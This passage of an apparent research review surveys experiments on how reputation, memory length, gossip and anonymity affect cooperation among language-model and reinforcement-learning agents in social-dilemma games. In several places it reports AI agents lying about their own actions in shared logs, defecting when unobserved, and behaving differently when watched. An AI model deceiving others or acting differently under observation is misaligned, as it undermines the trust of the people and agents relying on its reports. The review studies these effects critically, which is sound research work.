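The deeper record may also have been hard to use. The sample prompt covers three rounds in 14 entries, which describe only six encounters. Five appear twice and one appears four times, mainly because the agent's history contains its partner's history and vice versa. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that the format, rather than the information, may be the problem. They could test this by listing each encounter once and labeling whether the other player had recently cooperated.

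### Longer memories of the same partner

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested much longer records. They had seven openly available models play the same four types of game for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round. All players in a game were copies of the same model and stayed together throughout, so the experiment tested direct rather than indirect reciprocity. The models saw between 0 and 80 past rounds and wrote out their reasoning before each choice. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times.

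The table shows the average cooperation rate across the seven models. In the traveler's dilemma, only choosing 5 counts as cooperation.

| Game | No rounds shown | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| Public goods game | 14% | 78% | 63% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 74% | 59% | 39% |
| Trust game | 4% | 58% | 40% | 23% |

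Removing the whole record reduced cooperation far more than shortening it. With no record, cooperation fell to 0.44 of its level with two visible rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, and to 0.07 in the trust game. Players couldn't recognise a cooperative partner without a record, and they couldn't earn a partner's trust because the partner couldn't see their past actions either.

Liu and colleagues counted 18 of 28 combinations of model and game in which cooperation fell when memory was extended beyond two rounds. In the other ten, it stayed at or above 95 percent. The effect varied widely by model. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two visible rounds, 36.2 percent with five and 20.6 percent with 80, while five other models cooperated essentially every time at all three lengths. In the trust game, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell only from 37.8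 to 34.8 percent.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the prompt alone caused the loss of cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, they replaced the oldest 78 with made-up rounds of mutual cooperation and left the latest two unchanged. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The prompt still showed 80 rounds, so the loss must have come mainly from what those rounds contained.

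A short record can therefore work like forgiveness. Players who see only the last two rounds lose sight of a defection after two more and can start again. When players see 80 rounds, one early defection can lead to retaliation that stays visible long afterwards. Ellison's model solves a similar problem by having players forgive past defections at random times. Liu and colleagues also paired models that saw two rounds with copies that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama-4-Scout copy that saw two rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner.

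Written reasoning usually made the decline worse. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 100 percent of the time when it answered directly. Reasoning also lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when there was no record. The seven models cooperated 43 percent of the time if they reasoned and 97 percent if they answered directly.

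But some direct answers were erratic. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79 percent of the time when shown three rounds of history and never contributed at any other history length. This doesn't look like a response to a partner's reputation. A small change to the prompt may have switched the model's answer, so researchers who compare only two lengths could easily mistake such a jump for an effect of memory.

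Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation in the public goods game. Afterwards, its cooperation rate in the trust game with 80 visible rounds rose from 34.8 to 100 percent. The examples were selected for their reasoning rather than the final choice, but 98 percent ended in cooperation. The trained model may therefore have learned to cooperate regardless of the record. It played only copies of itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would still refuse to cooperate with a persistent defector.

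These findings only partly explain why shorter records helped in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. Most of Liu and colleagues' models cooperated about as much in the prisoner's dilemma when they saw three past rounds as when they saw two. Tewolde and colleagues also found that the length of the record made little difference when partners were fixed. So if showing a third round reduces cooperation when partners change, the cause is probably something other than length itself, such as the more complicated records or the behaviour of strangers.

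### Simple rules in people and models

People also seem to prefer simple reputation rules. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which rules based only on the partner's own acts fit people's choices better than rules that considered whom the partner had refused. Students at Purdue mostly responded to how a partner had treated them personally. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which very long memories reduced cooperation among people.

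But more information sometimes helps people cooperate. Students at the University of Michigan cooperated more when they could see how a partner had treated the whole group. They had only three possible partners, and each record described someone they would probably meet again. A language model has a harder task when it reads about a long series of strangers.

Models can take context into account when judging an action. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, worked out which social norms different models apply to donors. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, a version of the standing rule. The researchers then simulated a population that judged its members by these norms, and the cooperation index was between 0.5 and 0.75 for most of the norms.

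Judging a donor is different from giving up some of one's own payoff to reward one, and a model that excuses a justified refusal in a story may still ignore the justification in a game. A direct test would show a model two partners who had both just refused to help someone, one a defector and the other a cooperator. If the model helped both partners equally often, deleting the information about how the refused players had behaved should not change its choice.

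## Removing the gossip and records that spread reputations

In most of the experiments so far, a program kept a record of what each agent had done and showed it to the next partner. In an online market, reputations depend on customers' reviews, and customers may write nothing, make mistakes or lie. Several recent experiments let AI agents spread reputations themselves and then take away their means of doing so.

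### Gossip among strangers

Zhu and colleagues built a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network) and tested it mainly in the donation game. In each round, a program pairs two agents who have never met and makes one of them the donor. The donor reads a log of public messages and a memory of its own encounters, then decides whether to give up 1 point so that the recipient gets 5. The recipient sees the choice, picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message about the donor. The message goes into the log, where all later donors can read it. No other agent sees what the donor did, and the recipient can lie about it.

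Nine copies of a model play 36 rounds, enough for every pair to meet once, and each agent is the donor four times. In the main version, agents are told that the game never ends, and points lose only 1 percent of their value per round. A selfish player who expects others to reward helpers should therefore help.

Agents in the comparison group decide in the same way but have no messages, and they are also told in their prompt that others won't observe the donor's action. They still remember their own encounters, but these memories help little because no agent meets the same partner twice.

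Zhu and colleagues also ran two versions with gossip in which a good reputation is worthless to a selfish player. In one, a point in the next round is worth a tenth of a point in the current round, which is below the threshold of c/b = 0.2. In the other, the prompt announces that the game will end after round 36. The table shows how often donors helped.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, later points count little | Gossip, known last round |
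| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answering directly | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning first | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |

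Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped anyone, so their surviving share is 0. The share is 0.36 for GPT-4o Mini and about 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

With gossip, every model helped at least 60 percent of the time on average in the main version, but for some models the rate varied widely between runs. The standard error for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 22 percentage points over five runs, which is close to the maximum possible for an average of 60 percent. Some groups probably cooperated almost fully and others hardly at all, as one might expect when both outcomes are equilibria.

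The zeros don't show how selfish these models are by default, because the prompt describes each agent as self-interested and rational and tells it to choose whatever brings the highest expected payoff. A model that never helps without gossip has followed these instructions. The prompt also includes a hint about how to find an equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues left out the hint for agents with gossip, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped more often (91 percent) and Llama 4 Maverick less often (58 percent). They don't report the same test without gossip, so the hint may account for some of the zeros.

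In the last two columns, agents still gossip but gain little or nothing from a good reputation. DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped helping in both cases if it reasoned first, and o4-mini almost did. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which Zhu and colleagues also class as a reasoning model, still helped about half the time when later points counted little. GPT-4o Mini helped at least 96 percent of the time in all three versions with gossip, whether or not a good reputation was worth anything. Deleting the messages cut its cooperation by almost two thirds.

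Seven of the models also never helped when the game had a known last round and no gossip. The published rate for GPT-4o Mini is 23 percent, but this is probably a copying error. Every figure in that row of the table matches the row for a different game, and the earnings fit only that other game's payoffs.

### The same removal in other games

That other game is a prisoner's dilemma in which five agents each meet once and both players decide whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 5. In the version that supposedly never ends, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91 percent of the time without gossip and 95 percent with it. Its surviving share was 0.96, compared with 0.36 in the donation game, even though helping took and gave the same number of points in both games. The six models that never helped in the donation game without gossip never cooperated here either.

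However, reasoning models sometimes kept cooperating without an audience. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers chose between high and low quality, and buyers chose between a cheap standard product and an expensive customised one. In the version with gossip, buyers posted reviews. High quality always earned the seller 1 point less, so without reviews a selfish seller should never supply it.

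| Model | High quality without reviews | High quality with reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning first | 11% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 26% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 20% | 67% |
| o4-mini | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answering directly | 17% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 35% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 13% |

Two models each kept cooperating without reputation information in one setting but not in another. Sellers based on o4-mini supplied high quality just as often without reviews as with them, although the same model never helped in the donation game without gossip. GPT-4o Mini, which had cooperated readily in the prisoner's dilemma, never supplied high quality without reviews and rarely did so with them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives while some chat models cooperate too much. That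 conclusion fits the two simple games fairly well but not the market results.

Reviews barely affected o4-mini's sellers, but its buyers chose the customised product 72 percent of the time with reviews and 27 percent without them. Measuring only the sellers' behaviour would miss this effect.

### What the messages have to contain

In theory, a truthful report of whether the donor helped is enough to sustain cooperation. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing each written message with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, all agents knew that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a negative one. In the other, the digits had no agreed meaning.

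Averaged over the eight models, donors helped 86 percent of the time when recipients sent written messages, 77 percent when they sent digits whose meaning everyone knew, and 43 percent when the digits were unexplained. For o4-mini, the rates were 98, 99 and 20 percent. In one example, an o4-mini donor refused to help because it saw no reason to expect any future benefit from unexplained signals. The recipient then sent a 0, the obvious choice for a refusal. Recipients may have used the digits sensibly, but donors couldn't count on others to interpret them the same way.

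Removing agents' shared interpretation of messages can reduce cooperation almost as much as removing the messages. Written praise and criticism avoid this problem because language models have learned what they mean from human writing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cooperation may depend on learned assumptions about reputation and punishment.

The messages had an effect even though some were inaccurate. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent publicly thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned one that had helped. Donors also seem to have used the log to tell partners apart. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused and never posted, the others helped it less and less as encounters and complaints accumulated.

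Letting donors describe their own actions did more harm, and for the weaker models it had nearly the same effect as removing gossip. The log contained the donor's account as well as the recipient's, and the donor could lie. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of helping fell from 94 to 15 percent, and only 15 percent of its reports were truthful. Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped helping. One of its donors reasoned that it could refuse and claim to have helped, because later agents wouldn't know whom to believe. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning still helped every time and always told the truth.

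### When agents can remember each other

Gossip matters so much in ALIGN partly because agents have no other way to learn about a new partner. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that removing gossip made little difference among agents that could choose their partners and meet them again.

The RepuNet system works through a series of prompts. After an encounter, each agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and gives it a score between −1 and 1. The agent also describes how other agents probably see it and decides whether to keep the partner as a contact for future encounters. If it is especially satisfied or dissatisfied, it can gossip to another agent, which then revises its opinion of the partner and may break off contact too.

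Ren and colleagues tested 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, agents decide whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, which benefits everyone but inconveniences participants. In the third, an investor gives money to a trustee, the money doubles, and the trustee either shares it as promised or keeps more. The table shows average cooperation in the last five rounds of five runs.

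| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Between 95 and 98 percent of cooperation survived without gossip, but only 10 to 22 percent survived without either gossip or reputations. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent when they removed reputations, but this is true only if they removed gossip as well. Gossip on its own seems to have helped somewhat, although the investment results varied so much between runs that the difference there could be due to chance.

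Agents in the full system may not have needed gossip because they could avoid anyone who had treated them badly. The gossip was also a poor source of warnings. In the energy scenario, about 90 percent of it was positive, and it most often concerned agents with good reputations.

Removing the reputations took away prompts as well as information. Agents without RepuNet still remembered past events, but they weren't asked to rate their partners, consider how others saw them, or choose contacts on that basis. Any of these steps could have raised cooperation. For example, asking an agent about its own reputation might remind it to behave well even if nobody else ever learns the answer. A useful control would ask agents to describe each encounter at the same length without mentioning reputation.

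Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents. Ren and colleagues do instruct some agents to put the group's welfare first and others to prioritize their own gains. Both kinds are present with and without the reputation system, so the comparison still shows what the system does for a mixed group. It doesn't show whether purely selfish agents would build a working reputation system, as most of Zhu and colleagues' models did. The 9 to 19 percent that survived is also hard to interpret, since it may come from agents told to be generous. Neither study shows how the models would behave without instructions about whose interests to serve.

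### Learning what a reputation means

The problem of the unexplained digits is worse for reinforcement-learning agents, because they start without any language and have to learn both how to judge others and how to respond to those judgements.

Anastassacos and colleagues described this difficulty in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Agents have to agree on what existing reputations mean and which actions deserve a good one. If all agents ignore reputations, none has a reason to earn a good one, as with ignored gossip. Reputations then don't predict how agents will behave, so no agent gains by starting to use them. A single agent that tries something new only loses points, and learning stops. Most of their learners ended up in such bad outcomes even though reputations were available.

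They proposed two remedies. One was to add agents with fixed rules, which give the labels a meaning that others can learn. The other was to change the reward to

αr + (1 − α)S,

where r is what the agent earned and S is what its strategy would have earned against a copy of itself. Suppose both players in a pair can pay 0.3 to give the other 0.5. Helping lowers r by 0.3, but two copies that help each other earn 0.2 each, so it raises S by 0.2. An agent that always helps therefore gets a higher total reward than one that never does if α is below 0.4, even if nobody has a reputation. Hiding reputations from agents trained in this way might change little, because the designer has already made cooperation worthwhile.

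In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without either remedy. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before an encounter, a gossip module combines the agent's scores with those of its neighbours in a social network. The agent then decides whether to help, partly based on its partner's score. Afterwards, a second module updates that score based on the pair's last two encounters. Both modules and the policy that decides whether to help learn only from the points the agent earns in the game.

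Ten such agents played a donation game in which the donor gave up 0.3 and the recipient gained 0.5. The agents learned to cooperate 73 percent of the time in a network where a few of them had many more connections than the rest. Agents trained with a standard algorithm learned to defect. They received the same scores as extra inputs but had no special modules for them.

Removing the gossip module clearly lowered cooperation, and without the direct-experience module, cooperation never developed. This doesn't mean that direct experience is a better source of reputations than gossip. All scores start at 0, and only the direct-experience module changes them in response to what agents do, so without it neighbours exchange opinions that aren't based on anyone's behaviour. Agents without gossip can still respond to partners they have met before, and each pair meets about five times per episode.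 As in the Clean Up experiment, the agents in each version learned under that version's conditions, so the results don't show what trained agents would do if their gossip suddenly stopped.

False gossip also reduced cooperation, which fell from 73 to 47 percent when Song and colleagues let agents manipulate the scores they shared. Cooperation also fell in larger groups, to 40 percent with 30 agents and 34 percent with 60, after the same amount of training. The team suspects that scores spread too slowly in larger groups because each score has to pass through more agents to reach everyone.

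In a network where everyone was connected, the scores surprisingly came to record whose turn it was to receive help. Agents lowered a partner's score by about 1 after helping it, raised it by about 1 after refusing, and helped partners with high scores. Two agents following this rule help each other in one encounter and refuse in the next. If one refuses when it should have helped, it has to help next time while its partner refuses, so it gains practically nothing by cheating.

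This is closer to direct reciprocity than to a reputation for kindness, because a high score shows that an agent is owed help, not that it has helped others. The loss of cooperation without gossip therefore isn't evidence that the agents had learned to reward those who helped others.

Cooperation also depended on the starting scores, reaching 73 percent when all scores started at 0 but only 38 percent when they all started at the maximum of 1. Song and colleagues suggest that scores near the maximum left little room to distinguish good partners from bad ones. An experimenter who replaces reputations with a default score should test more than one default, since the choice alone could change the result.

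### Who assigns the reputation

Gossip depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested the norms of 21 models with 43,200 short stories. In each story, one person helps or refuses to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and the model has to call the first person good or bad.

Almost all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but their judgments differed for people with bad reputations. Some models fell between image scoring and standing, with Claude 3.5 Haiku close to image scoring and many newer models closer to standing. Llama 3.3 70B often judged people negatively for helping someone with a bad reputation, which brought it close to stern judging.

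In the researchers' simulation, 100 people all adopt one model's verdicts. The person helped gains five times what the helper gives up, and people tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs. If everyone has the same opinion of each person, stern judging leads to cooperation in about 96 percent of encounters, the standing norm in 75 percent and image scoring in 51 percent.

Removing the gossip that gave everyone the same opinions reduced cooperation almost to zero under the norm of Llama 3.3 70B, which had previously produced the most. Cooperation fell much less under the norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

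Stern judging turns one disagreement into many. Suppose Ada refuses to help Dora because she considers Dora bad. Cem shares her opinion and approves. Ben thinks Dora is good, so he now considers Ada bad and refuses to help her, which makes Ben look bad to Cem. Under image scoring, Ben and Cem would both lower Ada's score even though they disagree about Dora. How much cooperation survives without gossip can therefore depend on which model judges the agents, even if their strategies and payoffs stay the same.

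When the researchers told four of the models acting as judges to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. In the simulation, this would help if people kept their opinions private, but it could reduce cooperation where reputations are public. The models' verdicts also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names, and even more with the kind of help people asked for, so two agents could behave identically and still get different reputations.

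Wei and colleagues found similar leniency in newer models when they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person public goods game. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid loaded words. Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, regardless of the other players' reputations.

The researchers then gave the models hints, either a summary of successful norms for two players or the aim of sustaining cooperation while resisting free riders. The models became more willing to approve of withholding when both other players had bad reputations, but only occasionally approved when just one did. In that second case, all 128 successful combinations in Wei and colleagues' theory require a player in good standing to withhold. The researchers call current models "overly forgiving" as judges and warn that free riders could exploit this in the long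 run.

Models can judge other players harshly. In ALIGN, agents mostly used negative tones when they wrote about an agent that always refused to help. But the same model wrote the messages and decided whom to help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its judgements from that of its decisions as a donor. A further experiment could separate them by keeping the same donors and having a different model write the messages.

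## Telling an agent that its own choice will not be recorded

When gossip is removed, donors no longer know how their partners have behaved, and they have less reason to worry about their own reputations. An experimenter can separate these effects by leaving the partner's reputation visible and telling the agent that nobody will learn of its own choice. In the Zurich experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher, students helped about half as often when they had no public score of their own. In a similar test by Jung and colleagues, language models changed their behavior much less.

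### Two measures of reputation

In the single-round test from SODE (Social Dynamics Evaluation), the model learns from a notice whether its choice will be public or anonymous. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, as in Milinski's prisoner's dilemma. A stranger with a score of +3 might have cooperated four times and defected once.

The 1,000 main trials cover all the possible scores about equally. Jung and colleagues calculate two differences:

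response to the partner's score = cooperation rate with partners at +3 to +5 − rate with partners at −5 to −3

effect of being recorded = cooperation rate in public trials − rate in anonymous trials

A model that cooperates with 70 percent of high-scoring partners and 20 percent of low-scoring ones has a response of 0.5. If it cooperates equally often when told that its choice will be recorded and when told that it won't, the effect of being recorded is 0.

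| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to the partner's score | 0.532 | 0.372 |
| Effect of being recorded | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Cooperation when anonymous and without information about the partner | 0.600 | 0.200 |

Reasoning models and chat models (which Jung and colleagues call "instruction-tuned") both responded far more to their partner's reputation than to the prospect of having one themselves. Having their choices recorded raised cooperation among reasoning models by 11.6 percentage points, less than a third of the 37-point difference among the students in Zurich.

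The result for chat models may be due to chance. If each group's figures come from 1,000 choices, random variation alone could easily produce a difference of 3.9 points, but would rarely produce one of 11.6 points. At some scores, chat models cooperated more when they were anonymous.

The share of cooperation that survived anonymity depends on both these differences and how often the models cooperated in public. For reasoning models, that share would be about 77 percent if they cooperated in public half of the time, and about 86 percent if they did so 80 percent of the time.

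The last row of the table covers trials in which the model knew nothing about the stranger and its choice was anonymous. A selfish model should always defect here, but reasoning models cooperated 60 percent of the time. The trial set includes only ten of these cases, so the rates are very rough. It also has no public trials without information about the partner, so we can't tell whether an audience matters more when the model lacks that information.

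### Why models favoured partners with good scores

The response to the partner's score is averaged over public and anonymous trials. For reasoning models, the average was 53 points. If they had ignored the score when they were anonymous, their response in public would have been 106 points, which is impossible. They must therefore have used scores at least somewhat even when their own choices had no effect on their reputations. Among the four simplified agents described earlier, only the one that follows a habit would do this.

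However, in SODE's prisoner's dilemma, a model may cooperate with high-scoring strangers only because their scores suggest they will cooperate with it, regardless of how they treated anyone else. This explanation doesn't apply to the donation game in Zurich, where the recipient makes no choice, so helping a generous recipient rewards past behaviour. Running the same test with the donation game would rule it out.

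Jung and colleagues also noticed that anonymous reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4. They suggest that these models may exploit very trustworthy partners when doing so can't hurt their reputations.

The payoffs do make trustworthy partners more tempting to exploit. If a partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. The gain from defecting is therefore p + 1, which rises from 1 point against a partner who is certain to defect to 2 points against one who is certain to cooperate. In another SODE experiment, with repeated rounds, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote out this calculation and defected.

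But a purely selfish model would defect against everyone, and these models generally cooperated more as scores rose. The dip at +5 could also be random, since the trial set has only about 45 anonymous trials for each score. Record length may have contributed too. A score is the number of cooperative moves shown minus the number of defections, so +4 requires an even number of moves and +5 an odd number. A model may respond differently to a partner with five cooperative moves than to one with four, for reasons unrelated to trust.

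### Future opponents who never appear

Each episode of this test has one round, so the model's score never changes and the future opponents mentioned in the public notice never arrive. The test therefore measures how a model responds to a statement about its reputation, whereas the students in Zurich played 80 rounds and could see how others treated players with different scores. A model may interpret the statement correctly but have no basis for estimating how much a better score would help it.

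A model may have no reason to care whether its choice is recorded. In Jung and colleagues' basic prompt for the repeated game, the stated goal is to maximize the total score over the episode. If the single-round version keeps this goal, a model that takes it literally should defect under both notices, because points from future games don't count.

The two notices also differ in that only the public one includes the scoring rule, which labels cooperation as the good move. That label could encourage a model to cooperate even if it doesn't care about being seen. A better control would explain the rule in both conditions but add in one of them that the score will be deleted before anyone sees it.

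*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses more closely matched wording in an experiment on group voting. It varies one sentence, which says either that the other group members will see the model's name and vote or that the ballot is secret. A separate sentence says whether the vote will count in a performance review. Using both sentences in a social dilemma could distinguish the effect of being seen from that of being evaluated.

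### What the five models can tell us about others

Jung and colleagues tested three small reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-it). All five are open-weight models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

With so few models, the group averages may depend heavily on one of them. In SODE's repeated games, Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous programs than with exploitative ones, while the difference was 33 points for the DeepSeek model and only 2 for Olmo. The reasoning models' greater sensitivity to being recorded could also come mostly from one model. It can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two groups differ in their developers and training, and even the chat models had to write a short explanation with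 each choice.

Larger models might react differently. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in single games, and their explanations rarely mentioned trust or the welfare of both players. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), six of eight chatbots immediately chose to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. A seventh switched from cooperation to defection after correcting its analysis of the payoffs, and the eighth declined to choose.

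Anonymity can't lower the cooperation of a model that always defects, but being recorded could still raise it, perhaps by much more than 11.6 points. Some of the eight chatbots wrote that reputation would change their analysis, but this doesn't show how they would act. We can't tell from SODE's results whether being recorded would affect larger models more or less than smaller ones.

A reminder to think ahead might also matter. In the repeated games, Jung and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that the best choice in one round may not lead to the highest total score. The gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative programs then grew from 53 to 80 points. They call this a reminder about future reputations, but it doesn't mention reputation. They also didn't try it in the anonymity test.

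### Speaking in public or in private

Other experiments hide an agent's contribution to a public good, but they usually hide everyone else's too. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025), four GPT-4o mini agents played a single round with $20 each. The pot grew by 60 percent before the agents split it equally, so each agent got back only 40 cents for every dollar it contributed.

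In the private version, each agent went alone to a separate room and told a moderator how much it would contribute. In the public version, agents announced this in front of the others. They contributed about 60 percent of their money in public and 35 percent in private, for a surviving share of 0.58. Sreedhar and colleagues compare this 25-percentage-point gap with a review of 71 experiments on people, in which contributions were 6 percent higher when players knew what others had contributed.

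The agents spoke in a fixed order, so in the public version every player after the first heard at least one contribution before choosing. A generous start could have encouraged the others to be generous too, even if they didn't care who was listening. Only the first player had an audience but no information about the others' choices, so comparing first players across the two versions would isolate the effect of the audience, but five games per version are too few for a reliable comparison.

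The evidence for the overall gap is also weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.016 matches a one-sided test that treats all 40 agents as independent, but agents who hear each other's contributions aren't independent. Comparing the averages of the ten games would be safer.

### Visible contributions over ten rounds

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) followed groups of ten agents over ten rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, and in each round they decided what share of their tokens to put into a pot, which then tripled. They saw each member's contribution in the public condition, but only the group's average in the anonymous condition.

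Some groups also contained one or two programs that always contributed everything. In groups without them, agents typically started by contributing about 55 percent of their tokens. Hu and colleagues estimate that this rate then fell by 3.1 percentage points per round in the baseline condition, or about 28 points by the tenth round. Making contributions public offset this decline almost exactly, and so did adding one program that always contributed everything to an anonymous group.

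A one-round test would have missed this effect because visibility changed how contributions developed over time. But Hu and colleagues changed both what each agent knew about the others and what the others knew about it. An agent that sees individual contributions may keep contributing because it can identify other generous members, not because it wants to look generous. To separate these motives, an experimenter could show an agent everyone else's contributions while hiding its own from the group.

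GPT-4.1's contributions rose by an estimated 3.8 percentage points, relative to what it expected others to give, when contributions were public and the group included two generous programs. Hu and colleagues call this a "Chameleon Effect" and suggest that the model was pretending to be altruistic because others were watching.

A final round casts doubt on that interpretation. Agents played once more with nine strangers, none of them a generous program, and kept only a summary of their beliefs from the earlier game. GPT-4.1 generally contributed very little, DeepSeek-V3 about 4 of 10 tokens, and Gemini considerably more. Yet GPT-4.1 agents contributed more if they came from the public groups with two generous programs. If they had contributed more only to look good to those groups, they should have stopped when playing with strangers. Their summaries may instead have led them to expect generosity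 from the strangers too.

When two agents in Jung and colleagues' groups of five were instructed to keep cooperating, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more often if they were reasoning models and 10 points less often if they were chat models. The groups were always anonymous, so the experiment can't show whether names would have changed the effect.

### Expecting to meet the recipient

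In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide money and the recipient has no say. A selfish player should keep everything whether or not anyone finds out, as long as the game has no later consequences. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, asked ten models from 2024 to make this choice as people with randomly chosen personalities and backgrounds.

Some prompts described the recipient as a stranger the model would never interact with again. Others described a stranger it would meet after the game, or a friend. Eight of the ten models gave more when told they would meet the stranger. This is a broader response than in SODE, but the prompts did not specify whether anyone would record the choice or reveal it to others. The models could be responding to possible gratitude or retaliation from the recipient, which would be closer to direct reciprocity than to concern for public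 reputation.

Most models usually gave either nothing or half, so a small change in the average may mean that some choices switched between the two. Ma excluded trials in which a model miscalculated the payoffs. This left 96 percent of the trials for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, so Qwen's result describes an unusual selection of its answers.

Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models preferred equal splits in similar games, but that changing the prompt to hide the social context could shift their choices. A notice about anonymity also changes how a prompt describes the situation. Researchers could check whether this affects choices by adding an equally long notice about something irrelevant, such as how the computer stores the game's rules.

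### Models that don't react to the future

Some models may ignore a notice about their reputation because they ignore future consequences in general. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games in which players keep the same partner with games in which they switch partners. Switching partners removes the lasting relationship without telling players that their choices are anonymous.

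| | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed. Gemma had the largest decline among the models, at 5 percentage points, while Llama cooperated more when partners changed. A model such as Qwen, which cooperated in every round, would probably show no effect of anonymity either. To find out whether an audience affects such a model, researchers would need a harder dilemma in which it sometimes defects.

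Models can react to being watched in ways that a cooperation rate doesn't capture. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that statements about monitoring changed the variety of words models used (p = 0.031), while the described audience changed the length of their messages. The experiment had no cooperation game, so we can't infer from these changes in style whether the models would also have been more generous.

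Researchers sometimes promise anonymity without testing whether the promise has an effect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes every game as fully anonymous in its instructions and gives partners names such as "Anonymous43". This is meant to prevent any concerns about reputation that models may have learned from people. Every version of the game includes the promise, so its effect can't be measured from the results.

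The rules of a game can also contradict a promise of anonymity. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which a manager can punish other agents. In the anonymous version, agents who lose tokens aren't told who punished them, but they could work it out because only the manager can punish. If the manager behaves the same way in both versions, it may have realised that the others can still identify it.

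## What a collapse or a survival of cooperation shows

Removal tests measure behaviour, but people are mostly interested in the motives behind it. The same cooperation rate can have several causes, depending on what the agents had learned before the test, what the prompt told them to aim for, whom they thought they were playing and whether they believed the promise of anonymity. So if cooperation collapses once nobody can build a reputation, that does not by itself show that the agents only helped for what it earned them, nor does its survival show that they care about each other.

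### When the reputations disappear

Most language-model agents in these experiments never had a reputation in the game. For example, the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested without gossip knew from the start that nobody else would hear about their choices. Such a test shows how a model acts when there are no reputations, given what it has learned about them from human writing.

Researchers have usually trained a separate population of reinforcement-learning agents for each condition, as in Clean Up and in the experiment by Song and colleagues. If agents trained without reputations cooperate less, then cooperation is harder to learn without reputations. Agents that had already learned to cooperate might still keep cooperating if reputations were removed.

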